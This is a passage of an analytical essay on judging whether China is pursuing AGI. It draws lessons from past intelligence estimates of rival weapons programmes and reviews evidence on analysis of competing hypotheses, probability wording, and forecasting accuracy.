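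The briefings are said to cover China's AI strategy, where its work is advancing or struggling, and which American technologies its spies want. Most of that concerns capability. The strategy material might cover intentions, but nothing in the reports suggests that the CIA has learned what Xi thinks about AGI. The unit's existence shows that American officials take the competition seriously, which outsiders already knew.

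The agencies' public silence is a little more useful. They have told Congress that China wants to lead in AI, but have not said publicly that it has a crash programme for AGI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ordinary observers would notice a programme 30% of the time, that the agencies would detect 70% of those the others missed, and that they would make half of their discoveries public. The combined *d* is then about 55%, and silence lowers a 10% prior to roughly 5%, compared with 7% if only ordinary observers are counted. The last assumption is the weakest. Officials who wanted money for American AI would have a strong reason to reveal a Chinese programme, but officials with a single well-placed source might keep quiet to protect it.

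Secret briefings also change how much outsiders can rely on the companies' own statements. An intelligence official reportedly dismissed Altman's 2017 story of a Chinese AGI project as a sales pitch. If officials now share intelligence with the companies, an executive who says that China is racing may know something the public doesn't, or may be repeating a sales pitch that is now harder to dismiss. Outsiders can't tell which until somebody releases the evidence.

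## Past judgements of rivals' technology programmes

For some older rivalries, governments have declassified their estimates, official commissions have examined what went wrong, and historians have worked through the other side's records. These sources let us compare what analysts believed about a rival's technology with what the rival was doing. Four of the cases below concern weapons, and one concerns AI.

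### The German atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and when war began Germany still had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists. That alone alarmed the refugee scientists who urged Britain and the United States to build a bomb. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before any American bomb would be ready. He did not estimate how likely it was that they knew, but advised that "we dare not discount their knowledge". The historian Alex Wellerstein (2015) points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that Compton had no access to intelligence about German work.

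Compton was right about what the Germans knew. They had seen the same possibilities as the Americans at the same time, but they expected a bomb to be harder to build. For that reason, in 1942, just as the Americans moved from research to production, the Germans decided that they could not spare the resources and that nobody else was likely to succeed either.

Wellerstein also finds that American fears peaked when the Americans became convinced they could build a bomb themselves. If a country's estimate of a rival's progress rises whenever its own scientists become more optimistic, the estimate partly reflects the country's own progress.

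The British did better, concluding by the end of 1943 that the German bomb project was making no real progress. They had a spy at a German scientific publisher, they could track Heisenberg's movements more easily than they would have expected if he were working on a bomb, and they saw no sign of the huge plants Germany would need to produce one during the war. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely, but would not rule it out while any real possibility remained. That was a defensible way to decide whether to keep working, since relaxing too soon could have been disastrous, but it was no reason to think a German bomb likely.

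A month later Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, still told members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". By June he described the race in the past tense. In November the Alsos mission, which followed the invading armies to seize German laboratories, documents and scientists, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. A programme started because of a rival can continue after the rival turns out not to be competing. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the Los Alamos laboratory once the German threat had faded.

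### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental missile, and within weeks it launched the first artificial satellite. That December American intelligence agencies judged that the missile programme had an extremely high priority and might be "on a 'crash' basis". In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that mass production had begun. A CIA paper that June accepted his claim as fact, according to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history written for the CIA.

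A panel of outside experts then checked the idea of a crash programme against the number of test flights. In November 1958 they had expected 20 to 30 more tests by the following July. When they met again in August 1959, the Soviets had carried out only 15. The panel concluded that the pace was "deliberate". In their next forecast of missile numbers, which was still far too high, the agencies said that the Soviet effort was "not a crash program".

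| | Actual Soviet launchers | Joint forecast, February 1960 | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The agencies' main mistake, a reasonable one, was to assume that the Soviets would deploy their first long-range missile widely because they kept testing it. But the missile was cumbersome and its fuel could not stay in the tanks for long, so Soviet leaders chose to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller successor. The tests were real, but a country with no plans for a large force of these missiles would also have run them.

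By August 1960 U.S. intelligence agencies had found no operational Soviet launch site apart from the test range. They admitted in *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* that they had too little direct evidence, so they reasoned partly from what Soviet planners would probably want. The Air Force believed that Moscow wanted military superiority and expected about 700 launchers by mid-1963. The CIA's director estimated 400, and the Army and Navy 200. The Army objected that its colleagues were dismissing negative evidence as insufficient, which it said led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

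CIA analysts had worked out from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, but they could not explain why they saw no sign of these workers. The Air Force's explanation was that American intelligence was missing the evidence.

Satellites largely settled whether there was a missile gap. They returned their first photographs in August 1960, and by the following summer analysts had used satellite images to identify two missile complexes. Meanwhile, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, had called the gap a hoax. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, although the Air Force still argued for about 50. It also forecast 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. Once analysts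 could see construction sites and knew roughly how long each took to finish, they could forecast almost two years ahead without guessing what Khrushchev wanted.

Lowering an estimate can look suspicious. In January 1960 the defence secretary told Congress that analysts now considered what the Soviets intended to do, not just what they could do. Lyndon Johnson, then a senator, demanded to know why the "yardstick" had changed. The new method was more accurate than the old one, but its estimate for the following year was still at least 35 times too high. An analyst who lowers an estimate of China's ambitions today may also be asked why the method changed.

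### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented its Fifth Generation project to foreign experts in Tokyo in October 1981. The ten-year project was supposed to produce computers that could reason and converse in ordinary language. The plan was public, and there was good reason to take it seriously, because Japanese firms had recently overtaken American ones in memory chips after an earlier project organised by the same ministry.

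*The Fifth Generation*, a 1983 book by the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck, warned that Japan could take over leadership of the computer industry. The book was advocacy rather than an intelligence estimate, and it gave no level of confidence. Feigenbaum had also helped found companies that sold the kind of AI he wanted America to invest in. Also in 1983, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over the next decade. DARPA wanted the programme for its own military reasons, and the Japanese threat helped it persuade Congress to pay.

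People who read the Japanese plan as sincere were right. The project ran for about as long as intended, and its engineers built working machines for logical reasoning. But it cost only about $400 million, partly because Japanese computer makers lent it researchers and put in little money. Ordinary computers improved so fast that hardly anyone wanted the special ones, and the project never came close to building a machine that could hold a conversation. Those who gave the warnings had mistaken a ministry's plan for the will of the whole country and assumed that the technology would work.

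Of the five cases, this case is the closest to China's 2017 AI plan. Both governments published their aims, wanted industrial leadership, and wrote their plans before the methods that later mattered most were proven. The American response didn't achieve its main goal in machine intelligence either, although it helped fund advances in parallel computing.

### Iraq's weapons in 2002

In October 2002, shortly before Congress voted on using force against Iraq, the American intelligence agencies set out their joint view in a national intelligence estimate. In its published *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), they expressed high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was continuing its nuclear programme. They had moderate confidence that it did not yet have a nuclear weapon but would probably have one by 2007 to 2009.

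After the invasion of Iraq, investigators found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) called US intelligence agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements. The agencies were right that Iraq had missiles that could fly farther than the United Nations allowed.

The agencies drew their conclusions from old weapons that Iraq had never accounted for, its purchases of high-strength aluminium tubes, and informants' reports. Much of the case for mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who later admitted lying. The agencies estimated Iraq's chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 tonnes but conceded that they had little specific information about it.

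The agencies were also highly confident that they were failing to detect parts of Iraq's programmes. That belief made the rest of their case very hard to disprove, because they could attribute any missing evidence to Iraqi deception. Iraq had deceived inspectors before, so the belief had some basis. But it should have made the agencies less sure of their other judgements, since it implied that their evidence was incomplete.

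A disarmed Iraq also had reasons to behave suspiciously. Saddam Hussein told the FBI after his capture that he had feared looking weak to Iran. Suppose an analyst began with even odds that Iraq had banned weapons, and that Iraq would have obstructed inspectors 95% of the time if it had them. If the analyst thought a disarmed Iraq would obstruct inspectors only 10% of the time, seeing obstruction would raise the estimated probability of banned weapons to about 90%. If a disarmed Iraq would in fact have obstructed them 80% of the time, the correct estimate was about 54%. The National Security Archive (2012) obtained a CIA review that criticised analysts for not looking at Iraq's behaviour "through an Iraqi prism".

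Even compliance could look like concealment. When Secretary of State Colin Powell made the American case against Iraq at the United Nations in February 2003, he cited an intercepted order to remove mentions of "nerve agents". According to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, a later Pentagon report found that he had misread it. Iraq had by then adopted a policy of cooperation, and soldiers were trying to remove the remnants of its old programmes.

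The State Department's intelligence bureau came closer to the truth with the same evidence. It accepted that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons, but found no compelling case that Iraq had a comprehensive programme to get them. It thought the tubes were probably for artillery rockets, partly because the Iraqis had made so little effort to hide the purchases. The bureau still believed that Iraq had at least a limited nuclear effort, so its dissent was only partly right. It did better because it treated what Saddam wanted and what Iraq was doing as separate questions.

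### Iran's halted programme

In 2005 American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In November 2007 they judged, also with high confidence, that Iran had halted its weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. They had moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted it by mid-2007. Press reports at the time attributed the change partly to intercepted discussions in which Iranian officers complained about the halt. Analysts considered whether Iran had planted the material and concluded that it probably had not.

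The 2007 US intelligence judgement that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003 has held up well. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003, and that some studies had continued until 2009. Documents that Israel took from an Iranian archive in 2018 also supported the judgement, although they showed officials planning to preserve some of the work. The US Energy Department was therefore right to express only moderate confidence in 2007 that the halt covered the entire programme.

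In a footnote that much of the public debate missed, the agencies defined "programme" as designing a weapon and secretly producing material for it. This left out the uranium enrichment that Iran was carrying out openly. Enrichment is the hardest part of making a bomb, so people who heard that Iran had stopped trying to build one drew a much broader conclusion than the agencies had.

The agencies also said that they did not know whether Iran intended to build nuclear weapons in the future, although they thought it was keeping the option open. They inferred that Iran had stopped mainly because of international pressure, which suggested that its leaders were weighing the programme's benefits against its drawbacks. This bears on the claim that China will not slow down, because leaders can want a technology and still stop working on it when the consequences of continuing get worse. Evidence that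 China's leaders want AGI would therefore not by itself show that they would refuse a joint slowdown.

### Why the same errors return

Many Americans who believe that larger models will lead to AGI repeat Compton's mistake by assuming that anyone intelligent in Beijing believes it too. Graham Webster, a China specialist at Stanford, told Transformer that he did not see the "epic, messianic narrative" of American AI in most Chinese discussion. But this difference may not be permanent. The Soviet Union had only a modest bomb project until Stalin ordered a crash programme in August 1945, within weeks of Hiroshima. If Chinese leaders are holding back because they doubt that AGI is near, a striking American success could change their minds quickly.

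Analysts can easily misread concealment because states hide past work, embarrassing weaknesses and ordinary commercial secrets as well as active programmes. LobeLog's *Declassified CIA Document says Reasons for Iraqi deception about WMDs were misread* describes how the journalist Scott Peterson applied the lesson of Iraq to Iran, which seemed to be erasing traces of weapons work it had already stopped. A Chinese lab that hides where it gets its chips may similarly be hiding only a breach of export controls.

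Analysts are most likely to rely too heavily on one source when they have few others. They used Khrushchev's boast and Curveball's stories to fill gaps in the evidence that nobody could fill in any other way. In the debate about China, a leaked transcript or one translator's choice of words can be used in the same way.

Pressure on analysts is harder to establish. The WMD Commission found no sign that the agencies had distorted their evidence on Iraq, and Time's *No Holds Barred* (2005) reports that the commission cleared the administration of pressuring analysts. However, the commission did not examine whether senior officials had exaggerated the intelligence. Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) objected that without knowing this, nobody could judge whether analysts needed more pushing from the White House or less. Carnegie Endowment (2004) had already found striking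 differences between the classified estimate and the version the CIA made public before the vote.

People can also slant a judgement without being ordered to. The 1960 missile estimate contained 36 dissenting footnotes, which according to Parkinson and Potter served the short-term interests of the services that wrote them. Predicting a large Soviet force strengthened the Air Force's case for more bombers and missiles. The CIA had its own reputation to protect, so the history it wrote may be too hard on the Air Force, but the forecasts support the criticism.

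### Who gains from a race story

Many people who say that the United States is racing China would profit if Washington believed them. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America "must win the AI war". Scale AI had won a Pentagon contract worth $249 million in 2022. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the administration on the AI Action Plan, and tied every proposal to it, including looser copyright rules for training data.

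Government agencies benefit too. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while its leaders warned about China. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms race "a critical asset" for American AI companies because it brings them government support.

Companies use the story of a race with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic says that America should keep advanced chips from China to stay ahead. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Both may be sincere, but believing in the race evidently doesn't settle which policy to choose, and each company has chosen the one that suits its business.

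Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has made the fullest case against the story that the United States and China are racing for dominance in AI. In 2018, he and Cave warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety. His 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, as quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), argues that the story started out as "a fiction" and in important respects still is one. He argues that a race needs more than one participant, that the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West and do not match how China approaches AI, and that the existing race to AGI is mainly among American companies.

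The public evidence supports Ó hÉigeartaigh if "race" means a state crash programme, but not if it means catching up with the frontier. The Lowy Institute describes Chinese labs as "doggedly in pursuit" of American models, and several of those labs now say they want AGI. His argument works best as a criticism of people who treat evidence of commercial competition as evidence of a national bid for dominance. A newer paper, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), is more cautious, finding only that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

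An interested party can still be right. In 1960 the Army was competing with the Air Force for money and had reason to want a low estimate of Soviet missiles, yet its estimate was closer to the truth than the Air Force's. Suppose an AI company would warn of a Chinese race 95% of the time if there was one and 85% of the time if there wasn't. An analyst who thought a race was 50% likely should raise that to only about 53% after hearing the warning. The analyst should give the warning almost no weight, but shouldn't treat it as evidence that there is no race. Any documents or chip counts that the company offers deserve the same scrutiny as anyone else's.

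People can sincerely believe claims that serve their interests. Wellerstein thinks that Compton's fears were both genuine and self-serving. Axios reported in January 2025 that Biden's senior officials were "unusually blunt in private" about wanting to keep China from winning in AI. Conversations with journalists are not entirely private, but these suggest that the officials believed what they said in public. That helps explain their policies but adds no evidence about Beijing, because sincere fears like Compton's can be mistaken.

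Sceptics also have interests. Chinese officials would like looser chip controls, so they have good reason to deny that there is a race. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has close links to Anthropic and also funded CSET and RAND, whose work helped shape Biden's chip policy. That funder therefore supported people on both sides of the argument.

A false story about a race can also become true. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a group of Cambridge essays warning that the idea of an arms race is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can fulfil itself. If Beijing started a crash programme because it feared an American one, people who had spent years predicting a Chinese programme would feel vindicated, even if they had helped to cause it.

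### Famous failures are a biased sample

People remember and study intelligence failures far more than successes, so a list of well-known cases makes analysts look worse than they are. Suppose that agencies get 80 of every 100 judgements right, and that half of their errors but only 5% of their successes become famous. That would produce 10 famous errors and 4 famous successes. Anyone who studied only those 14 cases would conclude that the agencies were wrong 71% of the time.

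U.S. intelligence also had a success during the missile gap period, which few people remember because nothing went wrong. In September 1961, the Intelligence Community found that new evidence "strongly supports" its earlier estimate of about 250 to 300 Soviet medium-range missile launchers. The commission that condemned the agencies' work on Iraq also praised them for discovering Libya's nuclear programme.

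Famous cases can also give a wrong impression of the direction of error. Four of the five cases here involved overestimates, but American analysts have also underestimated real programmes. In July 1949 the CIA thought that the Soviet Union would most probably test its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the test took place the next month. Analysts also seriously underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear work was much further advanced than the agencies had believed. In 2002 the agencies cited that discovery as evidence that Iraq was hiding more, so the earlier underestimate helped to cause the later overestimate. An analyst who has learned only from Iraq in 2002 may be too quick to dismiss signs of a Chinese programme.

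### How AI differs from missiles and reactors

Analysts can count missile launchers in photographs, and a launcher has only one purpose. Rendall and colleagues note that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that people measure its abilities imprecisely. Counting chips gives a rough idea of capacity but not of purpose. The panel that counted Soviet missile tests had another advantage, because a missile has to be flown before anyone can rely on it and the United States could detect the flights. A lab can train and test an AI model indoors and choose whether to disclose it.

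*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) adds that AI is intangible, spreads easily and is largely privately owned. In Germany, the Soviet Union, Iraq and Iran, the state owned the weapons programme, so finding it also revealed something about the government's aims. Finding a Chinese company that is trying to build AGI reveals much less about Beijing's aims.

AI is in some ways easier to observe than Soviet missiles were. Chinese labs still release papers and models that foreigners can test for themselves, while Soviet engineers did not publish their new missile designs. An outsider in 2026 probably knows more about what the best public Chinese models can do than the CIA knew about Soviet missiles in 1959.

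Analysts may still find it harder to agree about AGI. The arguments about the German bomb and the missile gap ended when investigators reached the laboratories and satellites photographed the launch sites, because everyone agreed on what a bomb or a launcher was. Nobody has an equally accepted test for AGI, so two inspectors with full access to the same Chinese lab could disagree about whether it was trying to build AGI, or even whether it had already succeeded.

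## Methods for weighing and revising a judgement

Two inspectors who disagree about a Chinese lab can at least find out why if each has written down the explanations they considered and how well the evidence fits each one. Intelligence agencies have taught analysts to do this for decades, but they adopted most of their methods without testing them.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, thought that analysts tend to settle on one explanation early and then collect support for it. He devised the analysis of competing hypotheses to stop them. After the failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's weapons, Congress required American agencies to use structured techniques of this kind, and Heuer's is one of the best known. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he advises starting with a group of people who see the problem differently, because individuals are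 poor at thinking of all the possibilities. Agencies now teach the technique in eight steps:

1. List the possible hypotheses.
2. List the evidence.
3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and rate how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis.
4. Remove evidence that does not help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up only the ratings that count against each hypothesis. The one with the least against it is the most likely.
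6. Check whether the result depends on a few ratings.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name future events that would support or undermine them.

The hypotheses must exclude one another, so the table below covers only one actor, China's top leaders, and only their first priority. A rating of +1 means consistent, −1 inconsistent and −2 strongly inconsistent.

| Evidence | Crash programme | Frontier catch-up | Adoption first |
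|---|---|---|---|
| The 2017 plan aims for world leadership in AI by 2030 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The state pays chipmakers to replace foreign suppliers | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The 2026 Five-Year Plan asks officials to "explore" paths to AGI | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Beijing held back imports of Nvidia's H200 chips | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Leading labs still publish their models' weights | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| **Total against** | **−4** | **−1** | **−1** |

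The 2017 plan and the chip subsidies fit all three hypotheses, so deleting them would leave the totals unchanged.

The other three rows count against a crash programme but leave catch-up and adoption tied. That tie may be an accident of Heuer's scoring, which counts a single −1 against each and so misses any difference in the strength of the evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that leaders who put adoption first would have held back the H200s 75% of the time, and leaders who wanted to catch up only 30% of the time. Suppose also that the "explore" clause had a 50% chance of appearing under catch-up and a 40% chance under adoption first. The chips then favour adoption by 2.5 to 1, while the clause favours catch-up by only 1.25 to 1. If the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, adoption is now twice as likely as catch-up.

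In *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer warns that assumptions about another country's national interest can drive an analyst's conclusions more than the evidence does. The −2 for the H200s assumes that a government in a hurry would take any good chips it could get. Someone who thinks Beijing fears dependence on America more than delay would enter −1 instead. A crash programme would still come last in this table, but by a smaller margin.

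### How the technique did when researchers tested it

*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a randomised trial with 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job. Half of them learned the technique over half a day and then had to use it on a puzzle. The other half did the same puzzle however they liked and learned the technique afterwards.

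In the puzzle, a man belongs to one of four invented tribes, which make up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of a region's population. The analysts had 12 facts about him, such as whether he used social media, and knew how common each trait was in each tribe. If the traits are independent, his chances of belonging to the four tribes are, by probability theory, 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%. He therefore most likely belongs to the third tribe, even though the fourth is larger.

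| | Used the technique | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Average error in the four probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Took account of the tribes' sizes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Final answer matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The differences in the first three rows could be due to chance, but those in the last two probably are not. Heuer's steps don't include prior odds, which may be why so few of the trained analysts used the tribes' sizes. An analyst of China who followed the same steps could easily forget to ask how often governments start crash programmes. Twenty of the 25 trained analysts also ranked at least two tribes as equally likely, compared with three of the 16 others whose rankings the researchers could check.

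The training made the analysts who used the technique much better at telling which of the 12 facts were informative, but this did not lead them to better answers.

Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis, so the trial arguably tested a careless version of the technique. Following the rule more closely might not have helped, though, because it discards useful information. A stronger objection is that the puzzle supplied all four hypotheses, so the trial could not show whether the technique helps people think of explanations they would otherwise have missed, which may be its main use in a case like China's. Dhami and colleagues reply to critics of their tidy puzzle that a technique that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to do better on a messy one, which is reasonable as far as adding up the evidence goes.

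*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) tested Heuer's technique on messier evidence and also found no benefit. In six invented cases, 227 Canadian graduates judged whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. The evidence came from informants of varying reliability and was expressed in vague words such as "likely". People who used the technique were no more consistent than those who didn't, and they tended to read evidence that favoured neither explanation as favouring one of them.

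Confirmation bias, which worried Heuer, may also be less common than he thought. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024), most of the 62 Dutch military analysts did not show it. In a separate experiment with 161 university staff and students, a table with hypotheses in rows and evidence in columns reduced the bias, but Heuer's layout did not.

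In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock call it "probably wrong" to say, as supporters of structured techniques often do, that the techniques are at least better than nothing. The trials support their view. A table of hypotheses is still an easy way to find evidence that doesn't help distinguish between them, but analysts shouldn't treat its totals as an answer.

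Likelihood ratios have not reliably improved judgement either. In *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020), a method based on Bayes's theorem, the rule behind those ratios, improved accuracy no more than Heuer's method did. Writing the ratios down makes an argument easier to check, but it doesn't necessarily make the answer right. Training may at least help people reason consistently. Karvetski and Mandel cite an earlier study in which 53% of analysts reliably chose the option they had rated more probable, rising to 83% after a short lesson using tree diagrams.

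Simple arithmetic on the analysts' answers worked better than any of these methods. In the British trial, adjusting each analyst's four probabilities so that they added up to 100% cut the average error by 35%. Averaging everyone's adjusted answers brought the total reduction to 61%. Part of this gain is little evidence of the analysts' wisdom, since averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount. But averaging the analysts' answers also improved the ranking of the tribes, which averaging random numbers did not.

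### What "unlikely" means

A good estimate can still mislead its reader. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff thought a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", and he took this as encouragement. The general who wrote the report later said he had expected readers to understand "not too good".

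Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office for national estimates, had met the same problem ten years earlier. An estimate of March 1951 called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but a State Department official took it to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

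In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) proposed assigning a number to each common phrase for likelihood. "Probable" would mean 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" would mean 93%, give or take 6 points. His colleagues didn't adopt the scheme. A later CIA survey, which Wark describes in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found that intelligence staff broadly agreed about "probable" and its equivalents but often disagreed about other expressions.

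American agencies now have an official scale. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets their standards for analysis, gives these ranges:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
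| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scale prevents the worst misunderstandings, but its ranges are wide. One analyst who puts a Chinese crash programme at 21% and another who puts it at 44% would both write "unlikely". The first analyst would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3 to reach the second's estimate. Dhami, Mandel and colleagues, in *Improving Intelligence Analysis with Decision Science*, recommend that agencies look into using numbers wherever feasible.

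The directive also tells analysts not to put likelihood and confidence in the same sentence. Likelihood is how probable something is, while confidence reflects how good the evidence and reasoning behind the estimate are. Two analysts may both put the probability of a Chinese crash programme at 14%, one after watching every known Chinese data centre for two years and the other after reading three newspaper articles. The second should have less confidence in the figure and expect to change it a good deal when better evidence comes in. "Low confidence that China is racing" is a particularly bad phrase because readers can take it to mean that China probably isn't racing.

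### How accurate intelligence forecasts have been

Famous failures are a poor guide to how often analysts are right. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit made between 2005 and 2011 against what experts on each subject established had happened. Unusually, the unit attached numbers to its forecasts.

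The forecast was on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Mandel and Barnes also calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The Canadians scored 0.074. If anything, they were too cautious, especially on harder and more important questions. Their forecasts would have fitted the outcomes better if a 75% had been closer to 90%.

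About a fifth of the forecasts with numbers were worded too vaguely for the experts to judge clearly whether they had come true, and Mandel and Barnes left those out of the main results. Counting them as partly right or unknown worsened the score only to 0.090, so the omission doesn't explain the good result. In a larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes could code only 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts. The ones they could code were again accurate and underconfident.

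The Canadian unit's record doesn't show that American or Chinese analysts are as accurate. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, report that most intelligence organisations don't track their own accuracy. The Canadian forecasts also mostly covered periods of up to about a year, whereas a state's pursuit of AGI could take many years.

### Tournaments and pooled judgements

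Organisers of forecasting tournaments ask precise questions with deadlines, collect probabilities from many people and score them afterwards. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* covers two years of one such tournament, in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved forecasters' accuracy by 6% to 11% in tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies, and that practice also helped.

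Pooling forecasts helps because individual errors partly cancel, but it can't remove an error that everyone shares. Suppose four analysts of China are each typically wrong by 20 points. If their errors are independent, their average will typically be wrong by 10 points. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the average will typically be wrong by about 16 points, and if all four rely on the same bad translation, it will still be wrong by 20. A panel that includes someone who reads Chinese documents, someone who tracks chips and someone who knows the labs' founders should therefore do better than a larger panel of people who read the same newsletters.

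Researchers still disagree about whether a pool of forecasters is more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports. Stastny and Lehner, in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018), compared American intelligence reports with a prediction market run inside the agencies and found the market more accurate. The reports gave their forecasts in words, so the researchers asked analysts to read them and estimate the probabilities they implied. Mandel objected, in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, that these estimates closely tracked the readers' own opinions. The readers' personal forecasts after seeing the reports were slightly more accurate than the market's. The comparison therefore shows only that reports without numbers are hard to score, not that they were less accurate than the market.

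### Why questions about intentions resist scoring

Analysts can't compute a Brier score without an outcome, and a question such as "Do China's leaders put AGI first?" may never have one. The leaders could keep their view private for decades, disagree among themselves or have no settled view. Even if China refused a joint slowdown in 2028, outside analysts would not know whether its leaders had put AGI first or had distrusted the Americans.

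One of the Canadian forecasts shows how analysts can partly get around this difficulty. It gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Although such a decision is private, the researchers could score the forecast by checking whether a war had started. They would have missed any decision to attack that a government later reversed.

Forecasters can similarly replace the question of whether Chinese leaders put AGI first with questions about events they will be able to observe. For instance, they could estimate the chance that, by the end of 2027, a Chinese central government document will set a dated target for AGI. Suppose that such a document has a 70% chance of appearing if leaders put AGI first, and a 5% chance if they don't. If a good panel of forecasters gives it an 18% chance overall, that implies a 20% chance that leaders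 put AGI first, because 20% of 70 plus 80% of 5 is 18.

The method still depends on the 70% and 5% estimates, which nobody can score directly. If the document had a 10% chance of appearing even if leaders did not put AGI first, rather than 5%, the same 18% forecast would imply only a 13% chance that they do. But a panel with a good record of forecasting documents, budgets and data centres has earned some trust, whereas a commentator who only makes claims about what Xi Jinping wants has no record to check.

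### Choosing indicators in advance

An indicator is an observable event that an analyst names beforehand as a reason to revise a judgement. *China's Advanced AI Research*, a CSET report by Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), contains the most detailed public scheme for China. The researchers began with a database of Chinese organisations and scientists working toward general AI, then drew up two lists of indicators and a list of keywords in English and Chinese. Software periodically searches the database, large collections of scientific papers, news feeds and the web for the keywords, and alerts an analyst to any matches. The researchers thought that 11 people could run the system.

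Some indicators would be informative, such as well-known researchers disappearing from view or computing power being concentrated in one place. Others, such as "investment decisions" and "hardware advances (in general)", would turn up every week whatever China's leaders wanted. The lists include no thresholds or deadlines, and very few entries would lower an analyst's estimate.

The keyword list also has mistakes. The Chinese term for "architecture search", a way of designing neural networks, uses the word for buildings. The entry for "intelligence explosion" means "knowledge explosion" in Chinese, so a search for it could miss a Party article warning of an intelligence explosion. The list includes the "relative strength index", a stock-trading measure, apparently because it shares its initials with recursive self-improvement. Hannas and colleagues called the lists a first attempt and invited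 experts to improve them.

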